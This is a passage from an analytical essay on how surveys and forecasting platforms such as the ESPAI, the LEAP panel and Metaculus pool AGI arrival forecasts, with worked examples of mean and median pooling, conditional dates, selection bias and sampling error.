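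Most of the 26-year shift in the ESPAI's date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from adding the FAOL answers rather than from median pooling. Adamczewski notes that when he applied his method to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones.

His mean-pooled dates support this. An equal mixture of the two mean-pooled curves reaches 50% when their probabilities sum to 100%, which happens in about 2080 if we draw straight lines between the points in the table. The real curves probably rise faster at first and then level off, which would make the date somewhat earlier. Combining the questions therefore gives a date in or near the 2070s under either rule.

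The raw answers to the fixed-years HLMI question allow a direct comparison of the two rules, with no fitted curves:

| Years from the survey | Mean probability of HLMI | Median probability of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 30% |
| 40 | 54.6% | 50% |

Among these respondents, the median probability reaches 50% after 40 years, whereas Grace and colleagues' combined figure for the same form is 34 years. For the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer is 20 years and their combined figure is 17. Taking the median might therefore put the HLMI date a few years after 2047. These differences are rough because people tend to answer in round numbers, but they are small compared with 26 years.

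The choice of pooling rule matters more towards the ends of the curve. Adamczewski compared the two rules for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations. Each time, median pooling gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, which makes the pooled forecast look more confident.

This explains how the combined 80% date can be 2103, earlier than the mean-pooled 80% date for either question. People who answered the FAOL question generally gave later dates, so including them can only have moved the median-pooled 80% date later. The median-pooled 80% date for HLMI alone must therefore be 2103 or earlier, at least seven years before the mean-pooled date of 2110. By contrast, an equal mixture of the two mean-pooled curves would be at only 65% in 2110, the average of 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL.

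The FAOL date of 2843 shows how a sceptical minority can push back the date an average gives. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to certainty, but a substantial minority are still low. The average is only 80% in 2843, the same as if a fifth of respondents gave FAOL no chance by then and the rest were certain of it. The year 2843 fits almost nobody in the survey as the date by which they are fairly confident of full automation.

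### The case for and against each rule

Mean pooling is equivalent to picking a respondent at random and then picking an arrival date at random from that person's curve. Each respondent has equal weight, so a minority's opinion affects the result in proportion to its size. If half of a community expects AGI within ten years and the other half expects it in a century, the pooled curve rises early, flattens and rises again, so the disagreement is still visible.

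Mean pooling has the drawback of giving little weight to extreme confidence. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says either 1% or 0.1%. The average is about 5% in both cases, although 0.1% is a far stronger claim than 1%. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0% when the second forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%.

Averages also tend to be too cautious when forecasters have different information. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved a general version of this in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, showing that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

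Suppose that an event has a 50% chance of happening and two forecasters each see a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the two clues together imply a probability of

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%,

but the average is still 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to adjust the average using past forecasts and outcomes, and they demonstrate it on forecasts of rain. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there are no past arrivals to learn from.

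Their theorem also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. ESPAI respondents' forecasts are unlikely to be, since their predicted wait for HLMI doubles when the survey supplies years and asks for probabilities instead of the reverse. Researchers also rely on much of the same public evidence, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different information. If most of them are overconfident, averaging could improve the pooled forecast by making it more cautious.

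*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) argues for averaging quantiles, which here means averaging the years that forecasters give for a fixed probability. It proves that averaging quantiles produces a curve with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but less variance. Averaging quantiles also performed better on professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth and inflation.

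This result does not transfer easily to AGI. In group B, both averages have a mean wait of 255 years, and averaging years cuts the standard deviation from about 530 years to 255. But it also moves the 50% date from 27 years away to 177, because the forecaster with the 500-year wait has so much influence. Forecasts of next year's inflation rarely differ this much, and "never" is a possible answer for AGI but not for inflation.

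The median avoids that problem, since one person with an extreme opinion can barely move it in a large group. However, it can fail to reflect the views of almost half the group. If 51 people in a community of 100 put the 50% point 100 years away and the other 49 put it 10 years away, the median is 100 years. If two of the 51 switch to 10 years, the median falls to 10 years. Assuming a constant yearly chance as before, mean pooling gives 27 years before the switch and 25 after it.

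Median pooling therefore protects poorly against selection error when a community has two camps of similar size. Slightly overrepresenting one camp could move the community's median date by decades. Adamczewski found such a division in the FAOL answers, where the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. He found no division as strong for HLMI, so the median-pooled HLMI date should be less sensitive to selection error.

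An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after the analyst combines their forecasts. If everyone learns of the same breakthrough and doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. The order does matter when the analyst averages probabilities. Forecasts of 10% and 90% average 50%, and doubling the odds of that average gives 67%. If the two forecasters double their own odds first, their forecasts become 18% and 95%, which average 56%.

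But with the geometric mean, one forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasts are. If another forecast is 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. For nearly every year in the 2023 data, many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean.

Adamczewski could apply the method only after replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits of 10% and 90%, it roughly matched mean pooling. In effect, mean pooling treats forecasts below 10% as 10% and forecasts above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski finds this hard to justify when the survey specifically asks for people's 10% and 90% dates. This informal comparison gives an idea of how much confidence an ordinary average discards.

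He says his confidence that median pooling is better than mean pooling is "very low". That seems right, since none of these arguments shows that one rule is best for every purpose.

### What a pooled date means

The ESPAI's 2047 is the median of an averaged curve. It is often described in a way that fits median pooling instead, which gives the middle researcher's own 50% date. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a "median estimate", which could suggest that half of the researchers put their own 50% date before 2047.

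Median pooling shows more directly than averaging what a typical member of a community expects. The pooled timeline may still not match any one member's, because the person with the median probability for 2035 may not have the median probability for 2060.

Mean pooling better suits someone who must plan around one set of probabilities and has no reason to trust some respondents more than others. The difference matters most for early dates. In the fixed-years answers, the chance of HLMI within ten years is 18% by the mean and 10% by the median. A government preparing for early arrival would not want to discard the opinions of the minority who consider it likely.

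Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of only the 50% date. This would also show whether a gap between communities is similar along the whole curve or exists only at one probability.

Changes between survey waves can be easier to interpret than differences between communities if the aggregation rule stays the same. There is some evidence that the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 does not depend on mean pooling. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form by comparing averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. A difference as large as the one they found would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001).

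It is uncertain whether AI Impacts kept the same pooling rule for the 2024 wave. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, but the code can pool by mean or median. Portfolio gives the 2024 dates without stating a pooling rule. It reports HLMI and FAOL separately, so AI Impacts did not replace them with a single combined date, and it presents 2042 as the latest date in the same series as 2047. If AI Impacts did switch to the median, the 2023 answers suggest that the switch would have moved the HLMI date a few years later. The change in opinion since 2023 would then be larger than the five years reported.

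## Headline dates calculated in different ways

A published date depends on other conventions besides the pooling rule. Reviews like 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares forecasts from five kinds of experts, often present several such dates together. The most recent headline dates are 2042 for the ESPAI's conference authors, 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and November 2030 for the website Metaculus. Each date is for a different event, and the institute's also assumes that its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

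### How the institute built its panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered surveys about once a month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that the panel's organizers wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The organizers listed people in four fields, then expanded the lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 to get enough participants.

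| Field | Where the institute looked | Names | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | Leading economists, especially those who study AI and technology | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | Research staff at institutions that work on AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

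Overall, 7% of the people on these lists took part, compared with 10% for the 2024 ESPAI. But LEAP takes more time, at 30 to 40 minutes a month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues give a larger total elsewhere, of 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The extra 59 may have joined through recommendations, since invited experts suggested 172 more people. The institute also invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part.

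Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, with prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Part of the money comes from a two-year, $1,071,000 Open Philanthropy grant, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

Murphy and colleagues also measured something that the ESPAI's organisers did not: whether people with a particular outlook were more likely to join. They counted experts as affiliated with effective altruism if they endorsed it, had funding ties to it or worked on AI safety or existential risk. By this broad definition, 14% of the people on the original lists were affiliated, but 28% of those who took part were. Affiliated experts were therefore about 2.3 times as likely to take part as the others:

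(0.28 / 0.72) / (0.143 / 0.857) = 2.3.

This is fairly close to the threefold difference the ESPAI's defender offered as an extreme case. The estimate is rough because some participants came from the expanded lists or from recommendations. It is also weak evidence about who answers a single short survey such as the ESPAI.

The institute corrects for the imbalance by raking, which adjusts the weight of each person's answers, one trait at a time, to bring the sample closer to the original lists. The traits include age, experience, region, affiliation with effective altruism and employment at a leading AI laboratory. Raking reduced the affiliated share to 12% and raised the share from leading laboratories from 8% to 16%, close to the target of 18%. Murphy and colleagues found that it made no substantial difference to their results. This is reassuring about the traits they measured, but those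 results come from the 2025 surveys and do not include the 2050 date.

Participation fell most at the start. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, followed by a further drop of 4%. The 23% figure looks slightly too high, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey, which is 18% below even the full 339. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys, about two-thirds of the 399 who had completed at least one of the first three.

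### Removing the assumption from the 2050 date

In the eighth survey, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming that it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for experts and for superforecasters. On that assumption, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

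LEAP usually uses median pooling. It asks each person for the years at which their probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, and reports the middle answer for each probability.

The institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the assumption. To remove the assumption, let q be the probability that a majority agrees before 2100, and G(t) the probability that it has agreed by year t if it does so before 2100. The unconditional probability is

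F(t) = q × G(t).

| Year | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts therefore give about a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. Their unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between their conditional answers for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional date is about 2057.

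The size of the correction depends on q. If the experts had given a 95% chance of agreement before 2100, their unconditional date would be about 2052. If they had given 60%, it would be later than 2065, and if they had given less than 50%, they would have no 50% date this century. Two communities with the same conditional date can therefore have very different timelines.

Removing the assumption probably does not reverse the order of experts and superforecasters. Both groups have a median q of 80%, so both conditional curves must reach 62.5%. The superforecasters' curve reaches 50% in 2047 and, if it then rises as fast as the experts', reaches 62.5% in about 2054. The order would reverse only if the superforecasters' curve took more than ten years to rise from 50% to 62.5%, compared with about seven and a half for the experts' curve, or if the superforecasters' q were below about 74%.

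The three-year difference is small and departs from the pattern in the first three surveys, in which superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than experts.

### Why the two medians may not multiply exactly

The 40% figure multiplies the median answer to one question by the median answer to another. The person with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second, so the result can differ from the median of individual unconditional probabilities. In this invented example, three experts give the same set of answers to each question in both cases, but the cases differ in which expert gives which answer to the second question.

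| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement before 2100 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| **Case 1:** chance by 2050 if so | 50% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Unconditional chance by 2050 | 47.5% | 72% | 10% | 47.5% |
| **Case 2:** chance by 2050 if so | 20% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Unconditional chance by 2050 | 19% | 72% | 25% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the true median is 47.5% in one and 25% in the other. The shortcut is exact if ranking the experts by how confident they are that AGI will arrive gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. It seems plausible that the two rankings are similar, but the institute would need individual answers to confirm this. It could then multiply each panelist's two answers and take the median of the products.

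### Forecasting what the panel will say

In November 2025, critics objected to how the institute had presented another LEAP question. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of panelists would then say each best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

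Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A model that predicts 55% of the vote for a candidate may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, added that even the probability of a panel verdict differs from the probability of the event. Suppose that someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it was, and 20% of the time if it was not. Their probability of a "rapid" verdict is

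0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question, and titotal suspects that others did too.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI would handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would load dishwashers in some homes. Because there was no slower scenario, the scenarios might have raised people's expectations.

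Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, replied to Bouchard that the "best match" wording also covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He agreed that the report should have included this qualification. He defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that the institute can score the answers and reward accuracy. His colleague Ezra Karger told titotal that the criticism did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

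The 2050 date is not affected by the confusion between vote shares and probabilities, because the 2026 question asked panelists directly for a probability and a year, not for a choice among three scenarios. However, the date is for a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen after AGI arrives. If they took two years to agree, the date for AGI itself would be 2048. The 80% could also understate the chance of AGI before 2100. Someone who thinks AGI has an 89% chance of arriving in time, and a 90% chance of being recognised by a majority if it does, would answer 80%.

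Being able to score a forecast eventually is less useful when the predicted date is decades away, though it is still a reasonable goal. The institute has promised at least three years of surveys, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2050 has to imagine who will be on the panel by then.

### Metaculus and its changing crowd

Volunteers who forecast on Metaculus can refine their estimates over time, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. They can also withdraw them while a question is open, so the published date can change from day to day.

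The site has two main AGI questions. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, which The Decoder describes as a single system that can do tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the maths section of a university entrance exam, and can also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who deliberately ask difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold.

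In October 2026, Metaculus put the 50% date for weakly general AI at 3 September 2027 and the 50% date for general AI at 8 November 2030. The middle half of the probability for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For weakly general AI, a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, and others may think that a system has already qualified.

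The date for general AI has moved in both directions. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed April 2030, based on 1,499 forecasters. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026 shows April 2033 and about 1,800 forecasters. By October the date was back to 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. These totals do not show how many of the original forecasters changed their minds, or how much the newcomers differed from them.

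Metaculus says it usually combines forecasts by taking a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. It excludes bots and withdrawn forecasts. In the site's example, three people give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person who said 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, although the other two have not changed their forecasts.

Recency weighting can have a similar effect in a large crowd. Suppose 1,000 older forecasts put the 50% date in 2035 and 300 newer ones put it in 2029. The unweighted median is 2035. If each newer forecast counts four times as much as an older one, the newer group has a total weight of 1,200 against 1,000, and the weighted median is 2029.

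Metaculus may calculate the AGI dates differently. On date questions, forecasters submit whole probability curves, and Metaculus also mentions "a weighted aggregate" as an alternative to the median. If Metaculus averages the curves, the newcomers in the example would move the date only part of the way.

Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that also adjusted for each forecaster's track record, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, that forecast was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary community forecast, with a Brier score (a measure of error in probabilities) of 0.107 compared with 0.108. This difference is no evidence about accuracy on AGI, because neither AGI question has resolved.

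Unlike LEAP's date, the Metaculus dates do not assume that AGI will arrive this century. Forecasters can place probability after the last year on the scale. In early 2025 they put 1.7% after 2199 for general AI, and the figure for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 2.0%. Leaving out the 1.7% would have moved the date for general AI by a month or two. The scoring may still favour early dates, because someone who wrongly expects AGI soon may not be penalised until the question resolves decades later.

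Two sites can publish different kinds of date for the same question. Manifold's undated copy gives an "expected" year of 2036. An expected year is normally a mean, which is later than the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

### Which dates can be compared

Individual forecasts involve no pooling, but they are often incomplete. In a comment under titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. Many different 50% dates are compatible with this probability for a single year. Bouchard also cites the financial analyst Adam Jonas, who thinks household robots need "about another decade". Jonas gives no probability, so this could be his 50% date or the year he considers most likely.

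| Source | Who takes part | Event | Assumption | Pooling | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at six venues | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | Mean in 2023; unstated for 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Invited specialists | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Agreement before 2100 | Median | 2050 |
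| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | Same as LEAP experts | Agreement before 2100 | Median | 2047 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Volunteers | One system passes a set of tests | None | Weighted by recency | November 2030 |
| Bouchard, December 2025 | One person | Capabilities in LEAP's slow scenario | None | None | Under 0.1% by end of 2030 |

The dates from LEAP's experts and superforecasters are directly comparable because both groups answered the same question in the same weeks, with the same assumption and pooling rule. The three-year gap could still reflect selection or chance, since 7% of the listed experts took part, compared with 90% of the invited superforecasters. The two Metaculus dates can also be compared with each other to estimate how much longer the harder event will take.

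Removing the assumption behind the experts' 2050 date moves it to about 2057, which widens the gap with the ESPAI's 2042 from 8 years to 15. The ESPAI's assumption is harder to remove because the survey had no question about the likelihood of a major disruption to science. If there were a 5% chance that one would prevent HLMI by 2042, the probability for that year would fall from 50% to 47.5%. That would make the ESPAI's date a little over a year later if the probability rises two points a year. Using median pooling for the ESPAI as well would probably narrow the gap by a few years.

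Arithmetic cannot convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another. Between the ESPAI and LEAP, the harder event has the earlier date, so the different definitions are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap between Metaculus and LEAP is more difficult to interpret, because a system could pass Metaculus's tests without outperforming leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

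Bouchard's forecast can at least be compared with probabilities for the same year. By the end of 2030, Metaculus gives general AI about a 50% chance, while LEAP's experts give less than a 20% chance of a majority verdict and don't reach 20% until 2039. Both probabilities are far above Bouchard's 0.1%, but the slow scenario includes household robots, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out, and allows AI to be much weaker than leading professionals at office work. A person could therefore consistently think either the slow scenario or AGI more likely.

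## How far people in the same group disagree

A community's 50% date is the middle of a wide range of opinions. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle 70% of individual researchers' 50% dates for HLMI spanned 43 years. By comparison, the gap between the ESPAI and LEAP's experts is 8 to 15 years, depending on the calculation.

### The range of answers in recent surveys

Adamczewski tabulates the answers of people who received the fixed-probabilities form in 2023. The waits below are in years. Fifteen percent of respondents gave a wait shorter than the 15th percentile, and 15% gave one longer than the 85th.

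| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |

Some researchers are nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by a date at which others give it less than even odds. About 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of arriving within 15 years, while half thought it would take at least 20 years to reach a 50% chance.

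The 50% waits for HLMI are lopsided in years, since 50 is 30 years above the median and 7 is only 13 below it. They are more symmetrical as ratios: 50 is 2.5 times 20, and 20 is 2.9 times 7. This is why the examples in earlier sections treat the logarithm of the wait as normal. The 15th and 85th percentiles of a normal curve lie 1.036 standard deviations either side of its centre, so the standard deviation of the log waits is

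σ = (ln 50 − ln 7) / (2 × 1.036) = 0.95.

The same calculation for FAOL gives 1.11, so researchers disagree even more about jobs than about tasks.

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years also disagreed widely. For HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%. Respondents disagreed even about one familiar job. When they estimated the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%.

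Adamczewski's own summary combines the HLMI and FAOL questions. In it, the middle half of experts gave the automation of all tasks or occupations a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. Part of the spread arises because the two questions are worded differently. The range of 7 to 50 years is a better measure of disagreement because it comes from one question in one form.

For the 2024 wave, Portfolio gives only the pooled dates, so it is unclear whether the spread changed as the HLMI date moved earlier. Respondents still disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, with 26% giving it at least a 25% chance and 49% giving it less than 10%.

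Researchers' answers to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 also varied widely. Besides the 22% who thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. Another 3.9% thought it impossible. The remaining 30% either expected it later or gave no estimate.

LEAP's 2026 survey included a question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among experts who had also answered in 2025, 53% considered a "technology of the century" such as electricity the likeliest outcome, while 47% favoured some other level. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale between the two surveys, but among experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

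### Three meanings of a shaded band

Charts of AI timelines often have a shaded band around a line. The band can show one person's uncertainty (the width of that person's timeline), disagreement (how far apart different people's timelines are), or sampling error (how much the group's pooled figure would vary if the organisers repeated the survey with other people from the same community). In the 2023 ESPAI, these three quantities had very different sizes.

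| Quantity | Measured by | Range for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| One person's uncertainty | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | 2028 to 2073 |
| Disagreement between people | 15th and 85th percentiles of the 50% dates | 2030 to 2073 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval around the pooled 50% date | About 2046 to 2048 |

The last range comes from roughly converting the margin of error for 1,714 respondents, about 2.4 percentage points, into a little over a year either way. Surveying 100,000 researchers would narrow this range further, but they would presumably disagree with each other as much as the 1,714 did, and each would be just as unsure.

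Grace and colleagues publish a confidence band that shows only sampling error. A reader who looked only at the band could conclude that nearly all AI researchers expect HLMI in the late 2040s. They also plot a random selection of individual curves, which shows the disagreement better. Instead of the confidence band, Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, and he has "very high" confidence that this is an improvement. Murphy and colleagues plot percentiles of the LEAP experts' median forecasts and warn that these are not confidence intervals.

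In one of LEAP's 2025 questions, the range showing disagreement between experts was almost the same as the range showing a typical expert's uncertainty, which makes the two easy to confuse. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. The middle half of experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, which is disagreement. The median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which is uncertainty. Sampling error is much smaller. If about 270 experts answered, the 95% interval around the median would be roughly 16% to 21%.

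To compare uncertainty and disagreement, Murphy and colleagues average the experts' probability distributions and split the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Across all the questions that allowed the calculation, each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between people for 51%. The split is similar in the ESPAI, where the median 10%, 50% and 90% points are 5, 20 and 50 years away. A person with those three points would have a log standard deviation of about 0.90, compared with 0.95 between people. Squaring these gives shares of 47% and 53%. These shares are approximate, because the three medians need not come from the same person.

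LEAP's conditional range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, describes the typical expert's uncertainty, not how far the experts' 50% dates are spread. On LEAP's earlier questions, experts disagreed with each other roughly as much as each of them was uncertain. If that also holds for AGI, the middle half of their 50% dates would cover a similar period, and a quarter of the panel would have a 50% date before about 2039.

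*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the term "forecast uncertainty" for what is really disagreement between experts. Its example is another LEAP question from 2025, about whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it no more than 30%. If everyone had given the median answer of 60%, there would have been no disagreement, but each person would have been less sure of the outcome than the experts in those two quarters were.

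### How much two communities overlap

Suppose that the median member of community A puts the 50% date 20 years away and the median member of B puts it 30 years away. Both communities have the ESPAI's spread. If an analyst picks one person at random from each, the chance that A's member gives the earlier date is

Φ[ln(m_B / m_A) / (σ√2)] = Φ[ln(30/20) / (0.95 × 1.414)] = Φ(0.30) = 62%,

where m_A and m_B are the medians and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. In the other 38% of pairs, the person from the "later" community expects AGI sooner. Someone's community is therefore a weak guide to their date, even when the medians are ten years apart.

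Murphy and colleagues found real differences of about this size between experts and the general public. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Cliff's δ, the share of expert–public pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower, was 0.29. If ties count as half, the expert had the higher forecast in about 64% of pairs. Across all the questions with a clear link to AI progress, δ was 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

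A p-value measures how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be by chance alone, so it depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference. In the next table, A's median is 20 years, and B's is just late enough for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| People in each group | Medians (years) | Chance that A's member gives the earlier date |
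|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 and 42 | 71% |
| 100 | 20 and 28 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 22 | 53% |

With 1,000 people in each group, an analyst could be confident that the communities differ when their members are almost indistinguishable.

### Gaps between small panels

Small samples have the opposite problem, because chance can produce a large gap between groups with the same opinions. Suppose that 20 people answer a survey and their median wait is 20 years. The standard error of the median log wait is about 1.25 × 0.95 / √20 = 0.27. The 95% interval for the community's median is then

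20 × exp(±1.96 × 0.27) = 12 to 34 years.

The result does not depend much on assuming a normal curve. In a random sample of 20, the range from the sixth-lowest to the fifteenth-lowest answer contains the community's median about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. With the ESPAI's spread, that range would again run from roughly 12 to 34 years.

If two panels of 20 people come from the same community, their medians will differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in 28% of cases. Chance alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 20 and 30 years.

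LEAP's three-year gap between experts and superforecasters could also be due to chance. The experts' date was 2050, about 24 years away, and the superforecasters' was 2047, about 21 years away. If 200 experts and 60 superforecasters answered, and opinions within each group varied as much as in the ESPAI, two groups with the same underlying distribution of opinions would differ by at least this much in about 44% of surveys. Even if the gap is real, a random superforecaster would have an earlier date than a random expert only 54% of the time.

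Some comparisons use much smaller groups. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, only five AI specialists answered a question about the probability that Nick Bostrom would believe AGI existed by certain years. According to a review by the research group Convergence Analysis, the median for 2050 was 46% among AI specialists and 21% among superforecasters. Even in a random sample of five, all the answers fall on the same side of the population's median one time in 16, which puts the median outside the range of answers.

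Interview studies are also limited by small samples. Field and colleagues found that 20 of their 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. If the interviewees were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% would be 59% to 93%. Comparing frontier-company researchers with academics splits the 25 into even smaller groups. If, for example, 9 of 12 academics and 5 of 13 company researchers were sceptical of explosive growth, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in nine.

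### When the same median hides a split

Two communities can have the same median and very different opinions. Suppose everyone in community A puts the 50% date between 15 and 25 years away, with a median of 20. In community B, 45% of members say 5 years, 10% say 20 and 45% say 80. B's median is also 20 years, so comparing medians would show no gap, even though almost half of B expects AGI within a decade and nobody in A does.

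B's median is also unstable. In a random sample of 19 members, the median would be 5 or 80 years about two-thirds of the time. The organisers could repeat the survey and conclude that opinion had shifted by 75 years.

Real surveys have milder versions of this, such as the two clusters in the ESPAI's FAOL answers. In the Cybernews poll, the median falls in the three-to-five-year band, but fewer than a fifth of the researchers chose it. More thought AGI already existed than chose that band, and about 34% thought AGI impossible, expected it later or gave no estimate. The researchers also disagreed about what AGI requires, with 52.4% saying it needed a fundamental discovery and 19.4% considering current methods sufficient.

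### Small gaps can matter for early dates

A ten-year gap between medians can matter even when communities overlap, because it can go with a large proportional difference in how many people expect AGI very soon. The next table uses the earlier communities, with medians of 20 and 30 years and a standard deviation of 0.95.

| 50% date is within | Share of A (median 20) | Share of B (median 30) | Ratio |
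|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3% | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 7.2% | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 23% | 12% | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 50% | 33% | 1.5 |

If one person is picked at random from each group, the member of A is only moderately more likely to have the earlier date. But members of A are more than twice as likely to expect AGI within five years, and that difference may matter more than the overlap between the groups to someone deciding whether to prepare for early arrival.

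Murphy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, 1.5 times the 50% expected by the median member of the public. But 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90%, almost four times the 6% of the public who did.

The figures for A and B depend on both having the same spread. If B's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.95, about 12% of its members would have a 50% date within five years, compared with 7% of A's, even though B has the later median. The medians alone therefore don't show which community has the larger share of people who expect AGI very soon.

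### Borrowed opinions

People's timelines can also agree because some people adopted theirs from others. The online essay *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that only a small fraction of those who report a timeline have worked one out for themselves. If so, many stated timelines could come from the same ten or so people. Listeners who treat each timeline as independent will think they have more evidence than they do, and friends or colleagues may settle on similar dates without good reason.

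Few ESPAI respondents had specifically studied when HLMI would arrive, so many of the others may have relied partly on what they had heard. This is plausible, but it has not been measured.

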